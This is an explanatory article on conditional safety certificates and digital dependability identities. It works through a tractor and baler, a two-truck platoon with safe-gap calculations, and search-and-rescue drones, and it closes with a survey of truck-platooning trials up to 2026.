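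In a ConSert, the requirement R becomes a guarantee, and the assumptions become two kinds of conditions, demands and runtime evidence. A demand is a safety property that one machine needs from another. Runtime evidence is anything else that the machines must check during operation, such as message delay or location. A ConSert also contains several guarantees of different strength, so when a condition fails, the machine can often fall back to a weaker guarantee.

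### How the baler's maker writes the certificate

The baler's manufacturer begins with a hazard analysis of the whole application, covering the baler, tractor, scanner and terminal. Schneider and colleagues assume manufacturers have agreed that the supplier of a TIM application is responsible for the entire automated combination. Nobody has that responsibility in a platoon of trucks from four companies. The hazards include the tractor accelerating or steering by itself during baling, and moving off or starting the power take-off when it should be standing still and someone may be clearing a blockage by hand.

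The manufacturer then decides which levels of guarantee to offer. The baler has three:

1. Full automation everywhere.
2. Full automation in specific areas only.
3. Very limited automation, which the baler can always offer. It cannot steer the tractor or start it from a standstill.

Each guarantee has to be precise enough for a computer to compare. The top one specifies a moderate integrity level for the baling service as a whole and a stricter level for particular failures, including self-acceleration at standstill. Another of these failures, labelled "LateAcc" with a limit of 30 seconds, is presumably a delayed start, in which the tractor doesn't respond to the operator's command at first, then drives off after the operator has climbed down to look.

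Next, engineers trace the causes of each hazard. They deal with causes inside the baler in the usual way. For causes outside it, they can make the baler tolerate the fault, for example by detecting implausible speed data, or they can write a demand that the tractor's maker must meet. They only have to consider systems that interact directly with the baler. If the tractor depends on a satellite receiver, that dependence belongs in the tractor's own certificate.

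Demands are not enough, because two safe machines do not always make a safe combination. The engineers therefore add runtime evidence, which can come from any check with a yes-or-no result. They can design checks that run inside the baler as they choose, but a check that needs data from other machines has to follow an industry standard, or those machines won't supply it.

Finally, safety experts or an authorised body examine the argument by hand. They must be convinced that each guarantee holds whenever its conditions are true. In operation, the machines only check which conditions are true.

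### Level d near housing, level c elsewhere

ISO 25119, the functional safety standard for agricultural machinery, grades safety requirements by agricultural performance level (AgPL), from a to e, with e the strictest. The level depends on severity, controllability and exposure, the same three factors as for cars.

If a tractor starts moving by itself, it could kill a person standing in front of it, who could do little to stop it. The ratings for severity and controllability are therefore the same everywhere, but the rating for exposure depends on the location. Near housing, Schneider and colleagues assume that bystanders are in danger for 1 to 10% of the operating time (6 minutes to an hour in a ten-hour day), which leads to AgPL d. Elsewhere they assume 0.1 to 1%, which leads to AgPL c. If people are present a tenth as often, the same failure will hurt someone about a tenth as often, so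 the standard accepts less rigorous protection.

This reasoning works for passers-by, but a farmhand who gets down to clear the baler is just as exposed in a remote field as in one beside a village. Engineers could use the lower level only if workers' exposure was also low enough, or if something else protected them, such as a switch that disables the restart when the driver leaves the seat.

### The certificate as a formula

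Formally, each guarantee g is the output of a Boolean function, which is a formula whose inputs and output are either true or false:

g = f(d₁, …, dₘ, r₁, …, rₙ)

The d's are demands and the r's are items of runtime evidence. Schneider and colleagues also represent the function as a diagram, written (D, R, BG, E, g). D and R are the sets of demands and evidence, BG is a set of Boolean gates such as AND and OR, and E is the set of arrows that lead from the inputs through the gates to the guarantee g. The arrows never form a loop. A ConSert is a set of these functions, one for each guarantee level of each service.

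They don't print the formulas for the baler, but a simplified version needs only five inputs:

- T_d: the tractor guarantees, at AgPL d, that it will not accelerate by itself from standstill.
- T_c: the tractor guarantees the same at AgPL c or better.
- S: the scanner guarantees its measurement of the swath's position.
- M: messages between the machines arrive on time.
- L: the location signal and a map place the tractor away from housing.

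With ∧ for "and", the three guarantees are:

g₁ = T_d ∧ S ∧ M

g₂ = T_c ∧ S ∧ M ∧ L

g₃ = true

Suppose the farmer's tractor offers only AgPL c. The tractor is in a remote field, the scanner works and messages arrive on time. T_d is false, so g₁ is false. Every input to g₂ is true, so the baler can steer the tractor and restart it after each bale.

Then the tractor loses its location signal. L becomes false, g₂ becomes false, and only g₃ is left. The operator has to steer and pull away by hand, although the field is as empty as it was a minute earlier. A tractor with AgPL d would have carried on:

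| Tractor | Location signal | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | Automatic steering and restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgPL c | Present, away from housing | false | true | true | Yes |
| AgPL c | Lost | false | false | true | No |
| AgPL d | Present, away from housing | true | true | true | Yes |
| AgPL d | Lost | true | false | true | Yes |

The software counts the lost signal as false. *Overture*, a 2022 online introduction to ConSerts by Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute that developed them, shows generated code that treats every unknown value as false. Its formulas also use only AND and OR gates, so turning an input from true to false can never turn the output from false to true. Missing information can therefore only weaken a guarantee or leave it unchanged. A NOT gate would remove this protection. If engineers had written the condition as "not near housing", a lost signal would make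 "near housing" false and the whole condition true, and the baler could restart the tractor beside a playground.

Wrong information is more dangerous than missing information. The map may have been made before the playground was built, or the receiver may report a position in the next field. For a tractor with AgPL c, L is then the only thing preventing an automatic restart near children. Schneider and colleagues say the location check would have to be safe in its own right, and simply assume engineers can achieve this. In practice, the check would need its own integrity level, which could cancel much of the farmer's savings from using a less rigorously built tractor.

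The formula also does not cover the transition when a condition changes. If the signal fails while the baler is steering, the operator needs time to take the wheel, and the engineers have to design that handover separately.

### Evaluation from the sensors upward

After coupling the machines, the farmer selects the baling application on the terminal in the cab. The machines connect and evaluate their certificates, starting with the leaf systems, which depend on no other system. The scanner, a leaf, checks its runtime evidence, determines which guarantee it can give, and passes that guarantee on. Each system further up does the same once it has the guarantees it depends on, until the baling application at the top has all its inputs.

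IESE's software does this with two checks. At composition time, it determines whether the machines could ever cooperate. Each demand needs a guarantee for the same type of service, with compatible values. For example, a demand for a speed below 3 metres per second matches a guarantee of at most 2. At evaluation time, which covers the rest of the operation, each machine's monitor keeps checking whether the conditions currently hold.

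IESE's main example is a robot arm that picks parts out of boxes while a person works nearby, and it shows how guarantees can pass upward as numbers. A laser scanner watches the zone around the arm, and the calculation assumes that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the zone is 2,500 mm deep and the scanner takes 95 milliseconds to react, during which a person covers 152 mm. Another 1,145 mm goes on allowances for measurement error and for a person's reach, which leaves 1,203 mm:

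1,203 mm ÷ 1,600 mm/s ≈ 0.75 s

The scanner can therefore guarantee that nobody will reach the arm within 0.75 seconds of its signal. The workspace, one level up, subtracts 0.05 seconds for network delay and guarantees 0.70 seconds. If the arm needs 0.9 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.6 from reduced speed, the guarantee is long enough only for reduced speed. The application at the top then runs more slowly, and no engineer has had to analyse this scanner and arm together.

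Working from the leaves upward rules out some combinations that might be safe. The software can add a machine to the group only if machines already in the group can meet its demands. If the baler needs a guarantee from the tractor and the tractor needs one from the baler, neither can be added first. Computer scientists have methods for such cases, and the slides for Rushby's 2007 talk, *Just-In-Time Certification*, give the pattern. If program A guarantees P when its surroundings ensure Q, and program B guarantees Q when its surroundings ensure P, then the two together guarantee both. The reasoning needs extra conditions, because without them each guarantee could depend only on the other.

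### What the implementations show

A ConSert monitor needs little computing power. IESE's generator produces about 150 lines of fixed code and around 10 more for each element of the certificate, so a certificate with 30 elements would take about 450 lines, which an engineer can review by hand. IESE timed the monitor on a circuit board with a 64 MHz processor and 256 kB of working memory, which it considers comparable to the chips in safety-critical products. The researchers fed only false inputs into one OR gate, so that the monitor had to examine all of them, and fitted a straight line to the running times as they added inputs. They measured only the calculation on a single device, not the time that machines need to find each other and exchange guarantees over a network, which could well be longer.

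The monitor also uses a majority vote over recent samples, so that a momentary dropout doesn't switch a function off and on again. With a vote over three samples, as in the speed test, taken ten times a second, as in one of IESE's code examples, the monitor would take up to 0.2 seconds to lower the guarantee after losing the location signal. A tractor at 10 km/h travels a little over half a metre in that time.

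None of this is a finished safety product. IESE's robot example runs on a version of the Robot Operating System that is not allowed in safety-critical applications, and IESE warns that its risk assessment may be incomplete. In 2022 IESE also had no way to validate the step that turns the generated code into an executable program.

Kabir and Papadopoulos mentioned industrial prototypes of ConSerts in 2020. Fraunhofer IESE's page for potential customers, *ConSerts*, offers methods, tools and runtime libraries but names no product in service that uses them. The certified tractors and balers on farms use AEF's digital certificates, which cover authenticity and compatibility. Researchers have also written ConSerts for truck platoons and search-and-rescue drones.

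### Foreseeing the interface instead of the machine

Kabir and Papadopoulos also apply their objection about unforeseen configurations to ConSerts, because engineers have to write every variant of a certificate in advance. Trapp and Schneider, two of the method's developers, had already conceded in *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems* (2014) that even the situations engineers anticipate may be too numerous to cover with variants. They explain that certificates need variants because two independently built machines would hardly ever match if each had a single fixed set of demands and guarantees.

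Different configurations of machines can share the same variant of a certificate. The baler's simplified certificate has three guarantees and five yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, of which only 24 can occur, because a tractor that meets AgPL d also meets AgPL c. An engineer can check all 24 in an afternoon, and the number stays the same whether the market offers 50 tractors or 5,000. A new tractor only needs an approved guarantee about self-acceleration, expressed in the agreed terms.

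So engineers only have to foresee the interface, meaning the services that machines provide to each other and the ways those services can fail. This answers the objection well as far as the number of partners goes, but it depends on two further conditions.

Manufacturers need a shared vocabulary of services and failures, and IESE expects standards organisations to define one for each industry. If the tractor's certificate covers protection against "unintended motion" and the baler's requires protection against "self-acceleration", the software finds no match and the farmer loses a function. Using the same word with different meanings is worse. One company may count a tractor creeping at 0.1 km/h as standing still, and another may not. The software would then report a match, and the baler would operate without the protection its certificate requires.

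Farm machinery makers know how hard it is to agree on meanings. Since 2001, engineers have met at events called plugfests, now run by AEF, to connect their products to those of competitors and check whether they interpret ISO 11783 in compatible ways. According to AgriTechTomorrow's *AEF Spring Plugfest Brings Ag Industry Together for Interoperability Testing*, they run up to 48 tests of 45 minutes each, and sometimes find that a product needs improvement. Safety terms would probably be harder to settle than message formats, because a misunderstanding about a rare failure might not show up in a 45-minute test. Manufacturers can also disagree about integrity levels. According to ISO, ISO 25119 doesn't set performance levels for specific applications, so each manufacturer specifies its own unless a standard for that type of machine sets them.

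The other condition is that somebody has written a check for every hazard that arises only from the combination. Rushby's slides describe two ways systems can affect each other outside their agreed interfaces. One is through shared resources. A tractor and a baler have separate computers, and Trapp and Schneider think separate systems are usually independent enough to combine through certificates alone. But the tractor and baler still share a data cable, and a faulty device that floods it with messages could delay a command to stop. The baler's certificate covers this case, because M becomes false when messages arrive late.

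Systems can also affect each other through the physical equipment they control. Suppose the baler commands a lower speed whenever the swath thickens, and a particular tractor responds half a second late. By the time the tractor slows down, the thick patch has passed and the baler is commanding a higher speed. Each machine behaves as its certificate specifies, but together they surge back and forth with a heavy bale behind the hitch. The baler could monitor whether the speed settles after each command, and its maker could add the result to the certificate as runtime evidence, but only if an engineer has thought of the problem. This is more likely because the baler maker is responsible for the whole application, so its hazard analysis should consider slow tractors in general. The analysis can't be expected to cover a peculiarity of one tractor that nobody at the company has driven.

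Trials with real machines can reveal some of these effects, and manufacturers still run them. In June 2025, about 100 people from AEF's member companies spent three days in Warendorf, Germany, running mixed-brand TIM combinations with balers, spreaders, mowers and harvesters under field conditions. AEF called the event a successful test of TIM's performance and reported strong demand for more, but its account gives no failure counts or safety results.

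## Safety models exchanged between trucks in a platoon

Trucks form a platoon on the motorway at full speed, so their software has to determine while they are moving whether they may drive close together, and keep checking as rain sets in or a sensor fails. By contrast, a farmer couples a baler to a tractor while both are standing still, which gives the software time to compare certificates and lets the farmer check things by hand.

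*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) to a platoon of two trucks, which may come from different makers. A person drives the leader. Software controls the follower's accelerator and brakes, partly using data that the leader sends by radio, and aims for a gap too short for a human driver to react in. A ConSert is only as good as its list of conditions, and most of the paper is about how engineers derive that list from a larger model, the digital dependability identity (DDI), and justify it.

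### What a digital dependability identity contains

Safety documents tend to be kept separately. The hazard analysis may be a spreadsheet, the fault tree a file in a specialist tool, and the safety case a long text that cites both. When an engineer changes the brake controller, somebody has to remember which claims in the safety case depended on the old one.

A DDI links these documents in one machine-readable model. It contains the guarantees a system gives to others, the evidence for them, and the demands other systems must meet. Engineers build it during design, an assessor certifies it when the product is released, and the maker keeps it up to date afterwards. Schneider and colleagues proposed DDIs in 2015 to cover all of dependability, but they worked out an example only for safety.

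The format has two main parts, an argument and the models that support it. Each follows a metamodel, which specifies what a model may contain and how its parts may connect. The argument follows the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group, a software standards consortium. The supporting models follow the Open Dependability Exchange metamodel (ODE), which the DEIS project defined. DEIS's *Engineering Framework for the Generation and Integration of Digital Dependability Identities* describes the second version of the ODE. The right-hand column below gives illustrative examples for a platoon.

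| Part of the DDI | What it holds | Platoon example |
|---|---|---|
| SACM argument | Claims, split into smaller claims until evidence supports each one | The follower keeps a safe gap |
| ODE design models | Functions, components and connections | Speed measurement, radio link, gap control |
| ODE hazard models | Hazards, their ratings and the resulting requirements | The gap is too short |
| ODE failure models | Fault trees, failure mode and effects analyses, Markov chains | Causes of a wrong speed value |
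| ODE threat models | Attacks and their effect on safety | A forged speed message |

SACM lets engineers attach a meaning to each part of a claim. In "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated", "hazard" can link to a definition, "H1" to an entry in the hazard log, and "sufficiently mitigated" to an agreed explanation. Software can then trace a change in the log to the claims that depend on it. SACM stores its links to outside models as plain text, so a change in another format doesn't break the safety case, but other software has to check that each link still points to the right place.

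Companies can use DDIs long before any trucks meet. A truck maker sends a brake supplier a DDI with the requirements, and the supplier returns one with the finished component. The supplier can keep most of its argument private and expose only selected claims through an interface. The two companies may use different names for the same thing, such as "connector" and "link", so the ODE includes a way to map one company's terms onto the other's.

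When two trucks meet, their software must do a similar merger without an engineer. DEIS would accept the combined system as adequately dependable if the software can fill in the whole merged argument without errors or missing references. This checks for completeness, but a complete argument can still be wrong. For example, if both trucks have the same radar defect and neither maker's fault tree includes it, no reference is missing, so the check can still pass.

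### How far back the follower must stay

The platoon's main hazard is a gap shorter than the safe distance, so the engineers need a definition of that distance. Reich and colleagues take it from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel's subsidiary Mobileye published in 2017. It describes a bad day. The leader brakes as hard as it possibly can, the follower speeds up until it reacts, and then the follower brakes only as hard as engineers can count on:

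d = [v_F ρ + ½ a_F ρ² + (v_F + a_F ρ)² / (2 b_F) − v_L² / (2 b_L)]₊

- d is the smallest safe gap, in metres.
- v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, in metres per second.
- ρ (rho) is the follower's reaction time, in seconds.
- a_F is the follower's greatest possible acceleration during that time, in m/s².
- b_F is the weakest braking that the follower is sure to achieve, in m/s².
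- b_L is the hardest braking that the leader could achieve, in m/s².
- [ ]₊ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first three terms add up to the distance the follower needs to stop. The last term is the distance the leader travels while stopping, which the follower can also use.

Take some illustrative inputs. Both trucks drive at 80 km/h, or 22.22 m/s. The follower reacts in 0.3 seconds, may accelerate at 1 m/s² in the meantime, and then brakes at 5 m/s². The leader brakes at 9.81 m/s², which is 1 g. In metres:

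d = 6.67 + 0.05 + 50.73 − 25.17 ≈ **32.3 m**

Suppose the leader reports 80 km/h but is actually travelling at 78 km/h. A slower truck stops in a shorter distance, so the follower has less room than its software calculated, and the safe gap rises to 33.5 m. If the true speed is 76 km/h, the safe gap rises to 34.7 m. Only over-reporting is dangerous here, because a leader that under-reports its speed makes the follower keep a larger gap than it needs.

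The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Exploratory Advanced Research Program* (2022) gives 50 feet (about 15 m) as the typical gap in a platoon, less than half the calculated distance. A human driver following two seconds behind at 80 km/h leaves 44 m, so a platoon that keeps the distance calculated from these inputs gains little.

A faster radio link would not eliminate the difference. Even a follower that reacted instantly would need 24.2 m, because the example assumes that the leader brakes at 1 g, harder than a loaded truck normally can, and that the follower brakes about half as hard. With the other inputs unchanged, a gap of 15 m is safe only if the leader cannot brake harder than about 5.8 m/s². Anyone who drives a platoon with gaps of 50 feet (about 15 m) is relying on such a limit or on trucks with closely matched brakes.

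### From a full safety case to a few conditions

Reich and colleagues give the hazard integrity level D, the strictest for road vehicles. They use a form of component fault tree to identify how the follower could end up too close. The software may get a term of the formula wrong, by calculating too short a distance for the follower's reaction, acceleration or braking, or too long a braking distance for the leader. It may also calculate the gap correctly but fail to hold it. The engineers write one requirement for each of these five failures.

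For each quantity, engineers can assume the worst value that could occur or have the trucks measure the current one. In the basic design, the trucks measure their speeds and the engineers assume the worst for everything else. In a later variant, the trucks also measure the radio delay.

The gap depends on both trucks, so the analysis has to cover both, but Reich and colleagues give the follower final responsibility for safety. If the radio link fails, only the follower can open the gap, and the engineers can't count on the leader's driver to help. The leader supplies its speed, which it can measure with its own sensors much better than the follower can from behind. As a rule of thumb, the team passes as few services and safety demands as possible between the trucks, since the makers have to agree on every one.

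Responsibility in this engineering sense determines which truck has to act when something goes wrong, but a court might still blame the lead truck's manufacturer for a false speed report.

Most of the DDI (the hazard ratings, fault trees and detailed argument) then stays with the maker and its assessor, who approve all the planned variants in advance. The truck carries a much smaller runtime DDI, essentially a ConSert, and the software that matches it with another truck's.

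The tools for this reduction were unfinished when Fraunhofer IESE's *Digital Dependability Identity* described them. ConSerts were meant to be part of the ODE, along with techniques such as component fault trees, but had "not yet been fully integrated".

### Losing a speed sensor

The leader has two ways to determine its speed. One uses the wheel speeds from its electronic stability programme (ESP), and the other calculates the speed from the engine's. With both healthy, the leader guarantees that it over-reports its speed by at most 2 km/h. With only the engine-based value, the limit is 4 km/h. The follower has three levels of its own:

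| Follower's guarantee | Leader's speed error | Radio delay | Follower's own speed measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, shortest gap | At most 2 km/h | Under 300 ms | Healthy |
| Medium quality | At most 4 km/h | Under 300 ms | Healthy |
| No safe platooning | No condition | No condition | No condition |

If both trucks are healthy and messages arrive within 100 ms, the leader offers the 2 km/h guarantee and the follower's top level holds. With the illustrative inputs, the follower then drives 33.5 m behind the leader.

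Then the leader's ESP fails. The leader can now guarantee only 4 km/h, so the follower drops to medium quality and increases the gap to 34.7 m. The platoon keeps driving without an engineer having to intervene.

Later, heavy rain disturbs the radio and the delay climbs to 350 ms. Both of the follower's useful guarantees depend on the delay limit, so they fail. The follower disengages from the platoon and relies on its own sensors.

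The 300 ms limit covers only the radio. The formula's reaction time also includes the time the follower's computer needs and the time its air brakes take to build up pressure. The worked example includes no time for either. Adding a total of 0.2 seconds for both increases the basic gap from 32.3 to 37.7 m.

Disengaging also takes time, and Reich and colleagues don't calculate how much. If the follower needs a full second to react using only its own sensors, it should be 51.5 m behind the leader at 80 km/h, but it starts from 34.7 m. If it slows to 75 km/h, the safe gap shrinks to 43.8 m, but the real gap still takes more than six seconds to grow that large. Braking to 65 km/h would open a safe gap in about two seconds but might startle the driver behind. The engineers could also build a reserve into the gap from the start, which would lose some of the fuel saving. For a crash to happen, the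 leader would have to brake violently during those few seconds, but bad weather can cause both the radio fault and the violent braking.

### Measuring instead of assuming

Worst-case assumptions keep the safety argument simple. An engineer who assumes that the leader can brake at up to 1 g has to justify that limit only once, perhaps from the physics of tyres, and the software never has to check it. However, the follower must then keep a longer gap for the whole trip, even though the leader almost never makes an emergency stop.

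With live measurement, the software calculates the worst case for current conditions only, so the gap can shrink when conditions are favorable. However, a measurement that protects against a hazard must meet the same integrity level as the hazard. Here that is level D, which requires redundant sensors and a demanding development process. A cheap sensor with a wide error margin may not let the follower drive any closer.

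The formula shows which measurements would be worth the trouble. Each row changes one thing in the illustrative example:

| Change | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3 m |
| Leader may be 2 km/h slower than reported | 33.5 m |
| Leader may be 4 km/h slower than reported | 34.7 m |
| Follower may be 2 km/h faster than it measures | 35.0 m |
| Follower reacts in 0.5 s | 37.7 m |
| Leader cannot brake harder than 6 m/s² | 16.3 m |
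| Leader cannot brake harder than 5 m/s² | 8.1 m |

Negotiating the leader's speed error reduces the safe following distance by 1.2 m. A tighter limit on the leader's braking could reduce it by 16 m or more, but this is one of the values that Reich and colleagues leave at its worst case.

*Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems* (2024) considers having the leader tell the follower how hard it can brake, either once when the trucks meet or continuously during the drive, and cites DDIs as an example of continuous evaluation. A single message is enough for a property that won't change before the next stop, such as the type of brakes, but not for one that can change during the drive, such as brake temperature on a long descent.

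Braking is hard to guarantee, though, because the follower needs to know the hardest the leader will ever brake, and brake tests normally establish only a minimum that a truck can achieve. Nobody can find that maximum on the road without an emergency stop. The leader's maker could enforce a limit in software, but a truck that can brake at 1 g would take 41 m to stop from 80 km/h instead of 25 m if it were limited to 6 m/s². This would make the follower safer but increase the risk to whoever is in front of the leader.

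### When the data are doubtful

A ConSert accepts a delay of 299 ms and rejects one of 301 ms, regardless of how certain the measurement is. Kabir and colleagues replaced such hard limits with a Bayesian network that estimates the probability of each of the follower's six possible states. Its inputs are the follower's speed, the speed limit, whether another vehicle or roadside equipment has confirmed that limit, and the distance between the trucks. Both trucks measure the distance, and the network accepts it only if their readings agree to within half a metre.

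Each state has an assigned action. A follower that is too close slows down, one that is dangerously close brakes to a stop, and one that cannot verify its situation switches to ordinary adaptive cruise control.

The team published six test cases, one for each state, and the network identified all six. The inputs in these cases have no uncertainty, so the tests mostly show that the engineers set up the logic correctly. In the case that leads to "cannot verify", the two distance readings differ by 0.7 m and the speed limit is also unconfirmed, so the test doesn't show that either problem alone would produce that result. The safe distance is 5 m in every case, even though the follower's speed ranges from 37 to 77 miles per hour. With the illustrative braking values used above, the formula would give about 19 m at the lowest speed and 71 m at the highest. Kabir and colleagues treat calculating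 the safe distance as outside their scope.

They also give one example with uncertain inputs, and the result is worrying:

| What the network concludes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Safe gap, legal speed | 53% |
| Safe gap, but speeding | 13% |
| Gap too short | 7% |
| Cannot verify | 26% |

The software acts on the most probable state, so the follower keeps driving as before, despite a 1 in 14 chance that it is already too close. Kabir and colleagues choose the more dangerous state only when two states are about equally likely.

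A better rule would weigh the consequences. Leaving the platoon uses some extra fuel, and staying too close may kill someone, so the follower should leave even when a short gap is quite unlikely. The engineers might set the threshold at a probability of 1 in 10,000. They would then have to show that the network's probabilities are accurate at that level, which is much harder than showing that one probability is larger than another.

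Kabir and colleagues suggested linking the network to ConSerts. Reich and colleagues, who include some of the same people, also left probabilistic reasoning for later.

### What changes with a third truck

Engineers can apply the distance formula to each pair of adjacent trucks in a longer platoon. A truck in the middle needs a certificate for both roles, because it follows one truck and leads another. If its wheel-speed sensor fails, the fault can affect the gaps both ahead of and behind it. It can offer the truck behind only the weaker guarantee, and its speed measurement may become too unreliable for it to keep following, forcing it to drop out.

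Although each gap still has a truck responsible for it, no truck is responsible for the string stability of the column, which means keeping small errors from growing from one gap to the next. The distance formula doesn't show whether they will grow. *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (2018) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove stability conditions for arbitrary platoon parameters, and turns those conditions into a monitor. In the paper's example, the monitor examines logged data, so it helps engineers judge a controller after a drive but doesn't protect the trucks during one.

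Some hazards affect people outside the platoon. *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning With Existing Infrastructure* (2026) warns that long platoons are a major danger on rural two-lane roads, where drivers have to use the oncoming lane to overtake. If each truck is 20 m long and the gaps are 15 m, two trucks take up 55 m of road and three take up 90 m. An overtaking car could run out of room even if every truck meets the guarantees it has given the others.

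The developers of ConSerts have proposed a framework for such group-level questions, called the B-Space. It is the complete set of models that systems use at run time to represent themselves and their interactions. Safety is not fully modular, so combining models of single trucks does not produce a model of the platoon. The B-Space therefore includes models at several levels, from one truck to a shared mission such as a platoon to a whole traffic system.

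The models also work on different time scales. The fastest react within milliseconds to keep a truck out of danger. Tactical models plan ahead, for example by arranging the speeds, gaps and order of vehicles for a lane merge over the next 30 to 60 seconds. Strategic models learn from incidents over hours or days. The models could run in the trucks, at a mobile phone mast or in the cloud.

A tactical model might put the truck with the strongest brakes at the back, or keep a third truck from joining before a stretch of two-lane road. The framework is still mostly a plan. Nobody had built all of it when its developers published it in 2018, and ConSerts cover only a small part of it. The developers had also not worked through a detailed ConSert case above the level of a single mission.

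A group manager could also fail, and if it runs in the cloud, it depends on the same kind of radio link that the trucks already have to treat as unreliable. Each follower would still need to be able to reject an instruction and fall back.

### What a signature proves

Suppose the leader sends the follower a guarantee, digitally signed by the leader's manufacturer, that the leader cannot brake harder than 5.8 m/s². The follower then keeps a distance of 15 m. Cryptography can confirm who sent a message and reveal whether anyone has altered it. In another of the DEIS project's cases, Armengaud and colleagues describe why such protection is needed.

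But the leader unloaded its cargo an hour ago, and an empty truck may brake much harder than a full one. If it can now brake at 7 m/s², the safe gap is 22.2 m. The signature on its safety model is still genuine, but the model is out of date, and in the worst case a follower that relies on it hits the trailer.

The signature shows only where the guarantee came from. Whether the guarantee is still true depends on the load, the tyres, the software version and anything else that may have changed since the maker signed it. ConSerts partly address this with runtime evidence, such as the health check on the ESP. But the leader's computer carries out the check, and the follower receives only the result. The follower's maker therefore has to trust that the leader's maker, a competitor, built the monitor properly and that no workshop has since fitted a part that interferes with it.

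The follower can check some of the leader's claims. Its radar measures how fast the gap is changing, and adding its own speed gives a rough value for the leader's speed. This would expose an error of 20 km/h, though perhaps not one of 3 km/h. Kabir and colleagues compare distance readings in a similar way. The leader's braking limit is the hardest guarantee to check, because the follower cannot test it until the leader brakes, yet it is also the guarantee that could shorten the gap most.

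Wrong data may come from a fault or from an attacker. The follower should back off immediately in either case, but the cause determines what has to happen afterwards. A workshop can repair a broken sensor, but if someone has stolen a truck's signing key, an organisation has to revoke the key and notify every other truck. Kabir and colleagues leave security out of their analysis by assuming that all the radio channels are adequately secure. The second version of the ODE includes threat models, which help engineers analyse an attack at design time but don't provide an organisation to run the revocation list for competing truck makers.

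### Platooning in 2026

Reich and colleagues demonstrate an engineering method but report no road trial, so there are no measurements of truck spacing, fuel savings or disengagements to judge it by. The software has developed since then. *Live in ConSerts* (2021) reports practical experience with using ConSerts for runtime safety assurance on microcontrollers, edge computers and the cloud.

Truck makers have also tried mixed-brand platoons with a different approach, agreeing on a protocol beforehand. In 2021, the EU-funded ENSEMBLE project used such a protocol to drive trucks from seven brands in a platoon on public roads near Barcelona. In 2022, ISO published ISO 4272, a standard for what truck platooning systems should do.

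By then much of the industry had lost interest. *Truck Platoon in Operation on I-70* (Lockridge, 2025) reports that Daimler Trucks had turned from platooning to autonomous trucks by 2019 and that Volvo Trucks North America also dropped its project. Peloton, a platooning start-up, ceased operations in 2021, and its competitor Locomation sold its autonomous trucking business in 2023.

Ohio continued to work on truck platooning. In an earlier project there, two trucks run by the haulier EASE Logistics covered nearly 44,000 miles, including more than 11,000 in platooning mode, according to TRC's *Rural ADS project update*. EASE estimated a fuel saving of about 10%, but nobody collected official fuel data. The trucks platooned only in carefully chosen conditions, with a trained driver in each cab. The follower's driver could override the system, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

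A new pair of trucks began hauling EASE's freight on Interstate 70 between Columbus and Indianapolis in April 2025. The following truck steers, accelerates and brakes automatically for parts of the trip, and a purple light on the cab shows police that the trucks are linked. DriveOhio (2025), Ohio's office for new transport technology, reported in its July newsletter more than 2,700 miles and nearly 50 hours of platooning over three months.

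One company, Kratos Defense, equipped both trucks, and one haulier runs them with drivers who had 260 hours of training. The follower never platoons with an unfamiliar truck, so its makers can analyse the pair in advance, as they would any closed system. Each truck also has a driver at the wheel in case something unexpected happens. This is a sensible way to run a trial, but it avoids the problem that DDIs are meant to solve.

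The same programme has since moved towards trucks that drive alone. In December, DriveOhio (2025) and its Indiana partner invited bids for Level 4 trucks, which need no human driver within their permitted conditions. Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026) reports a second deployment in March 2026, with three automated trucks for Nussbaum Transportation. By October EASE was using two cabless electric trucks to carry freight between its own sites in Marysville, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026). Ten days later the state's test was near its end, according to the headline of The Blade's *With automation test drawing to close, ODOT looks to trucking’s future* (2026).

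Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026) reports that Volvo is now hauling freight for a customer in Texas with autonomous trucks. An autonomous truck that keeps an ordinary distance needs no safety guarantee from the vehicle in front. It forgoes the 10% fuel saving from slipstreaming, but a haulier who can save a driver's wages may accept that.

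Chinese companies are combining the two ideas. According to S&P Global's *The global rise of autonomous trucks and last mile delivery* (2025), Pony.ai was the first company approved to run platoons with autonomous followers on expressways across provincial borders. If those followers carry no driver, their software has to open the gap by itself when a guarantee fails.

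## Three search-and-rescue drones that estimate their own risk of failure

A truck that loses its partner's guarantee can widen the gap and drive on alone, but a search drone with a failing battery must eventually land. If it flies home at once, its part of the disaster area goes unsearched in the meantime.

SESAME, an EU-funded project that ran from 2021 to 2023, developed software for teams of robots that face such choices. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official report, mentions five industrial applications in fields from healthcare to farming. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which three camera drones search an area together for people.

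The demonstration uses executable digital dependability identities (EDDIs). An EDDI turns the engineers' models, including fault trees, into software that monitors the drone in flight, diagnoses faults and recommends a response. It uses more of those models than the small certificate that a truck in a platoon carries.

### Four estimates in flight

| Tool | What it examines | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
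| SafeDrones | Battery charge, processor temperature, motors | The probability that the drone fails |
| SafeML | Recent camera images | How far they differ from the detector's training images |
| SINADRA | Detection uncertainty and the situation | How serious it would be to miss a person here |
| Security EDDI | Network traffic | Whether an attack is under way, and its goal |

The drones find people with a neural network, which tends to work well only on images like those it was trained on. SafeML compares a sliding window of recent images with a reference set of training images. If the training images show dry grass in sunshine and the drone is flying over snow, the pixel values follow a different distribution, and SafeML lowers its confidence in the network. A companion tool, DeepKnowledge, checks the activity of the network's neurons for similar warning signs.

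Neither tool can determine whether the detector has missed someone. SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment) uses a Bayesian network to estimate how serious a miss would be. If it would be very serious, the drone scans the area again. Otherwise it moves on to its next task.

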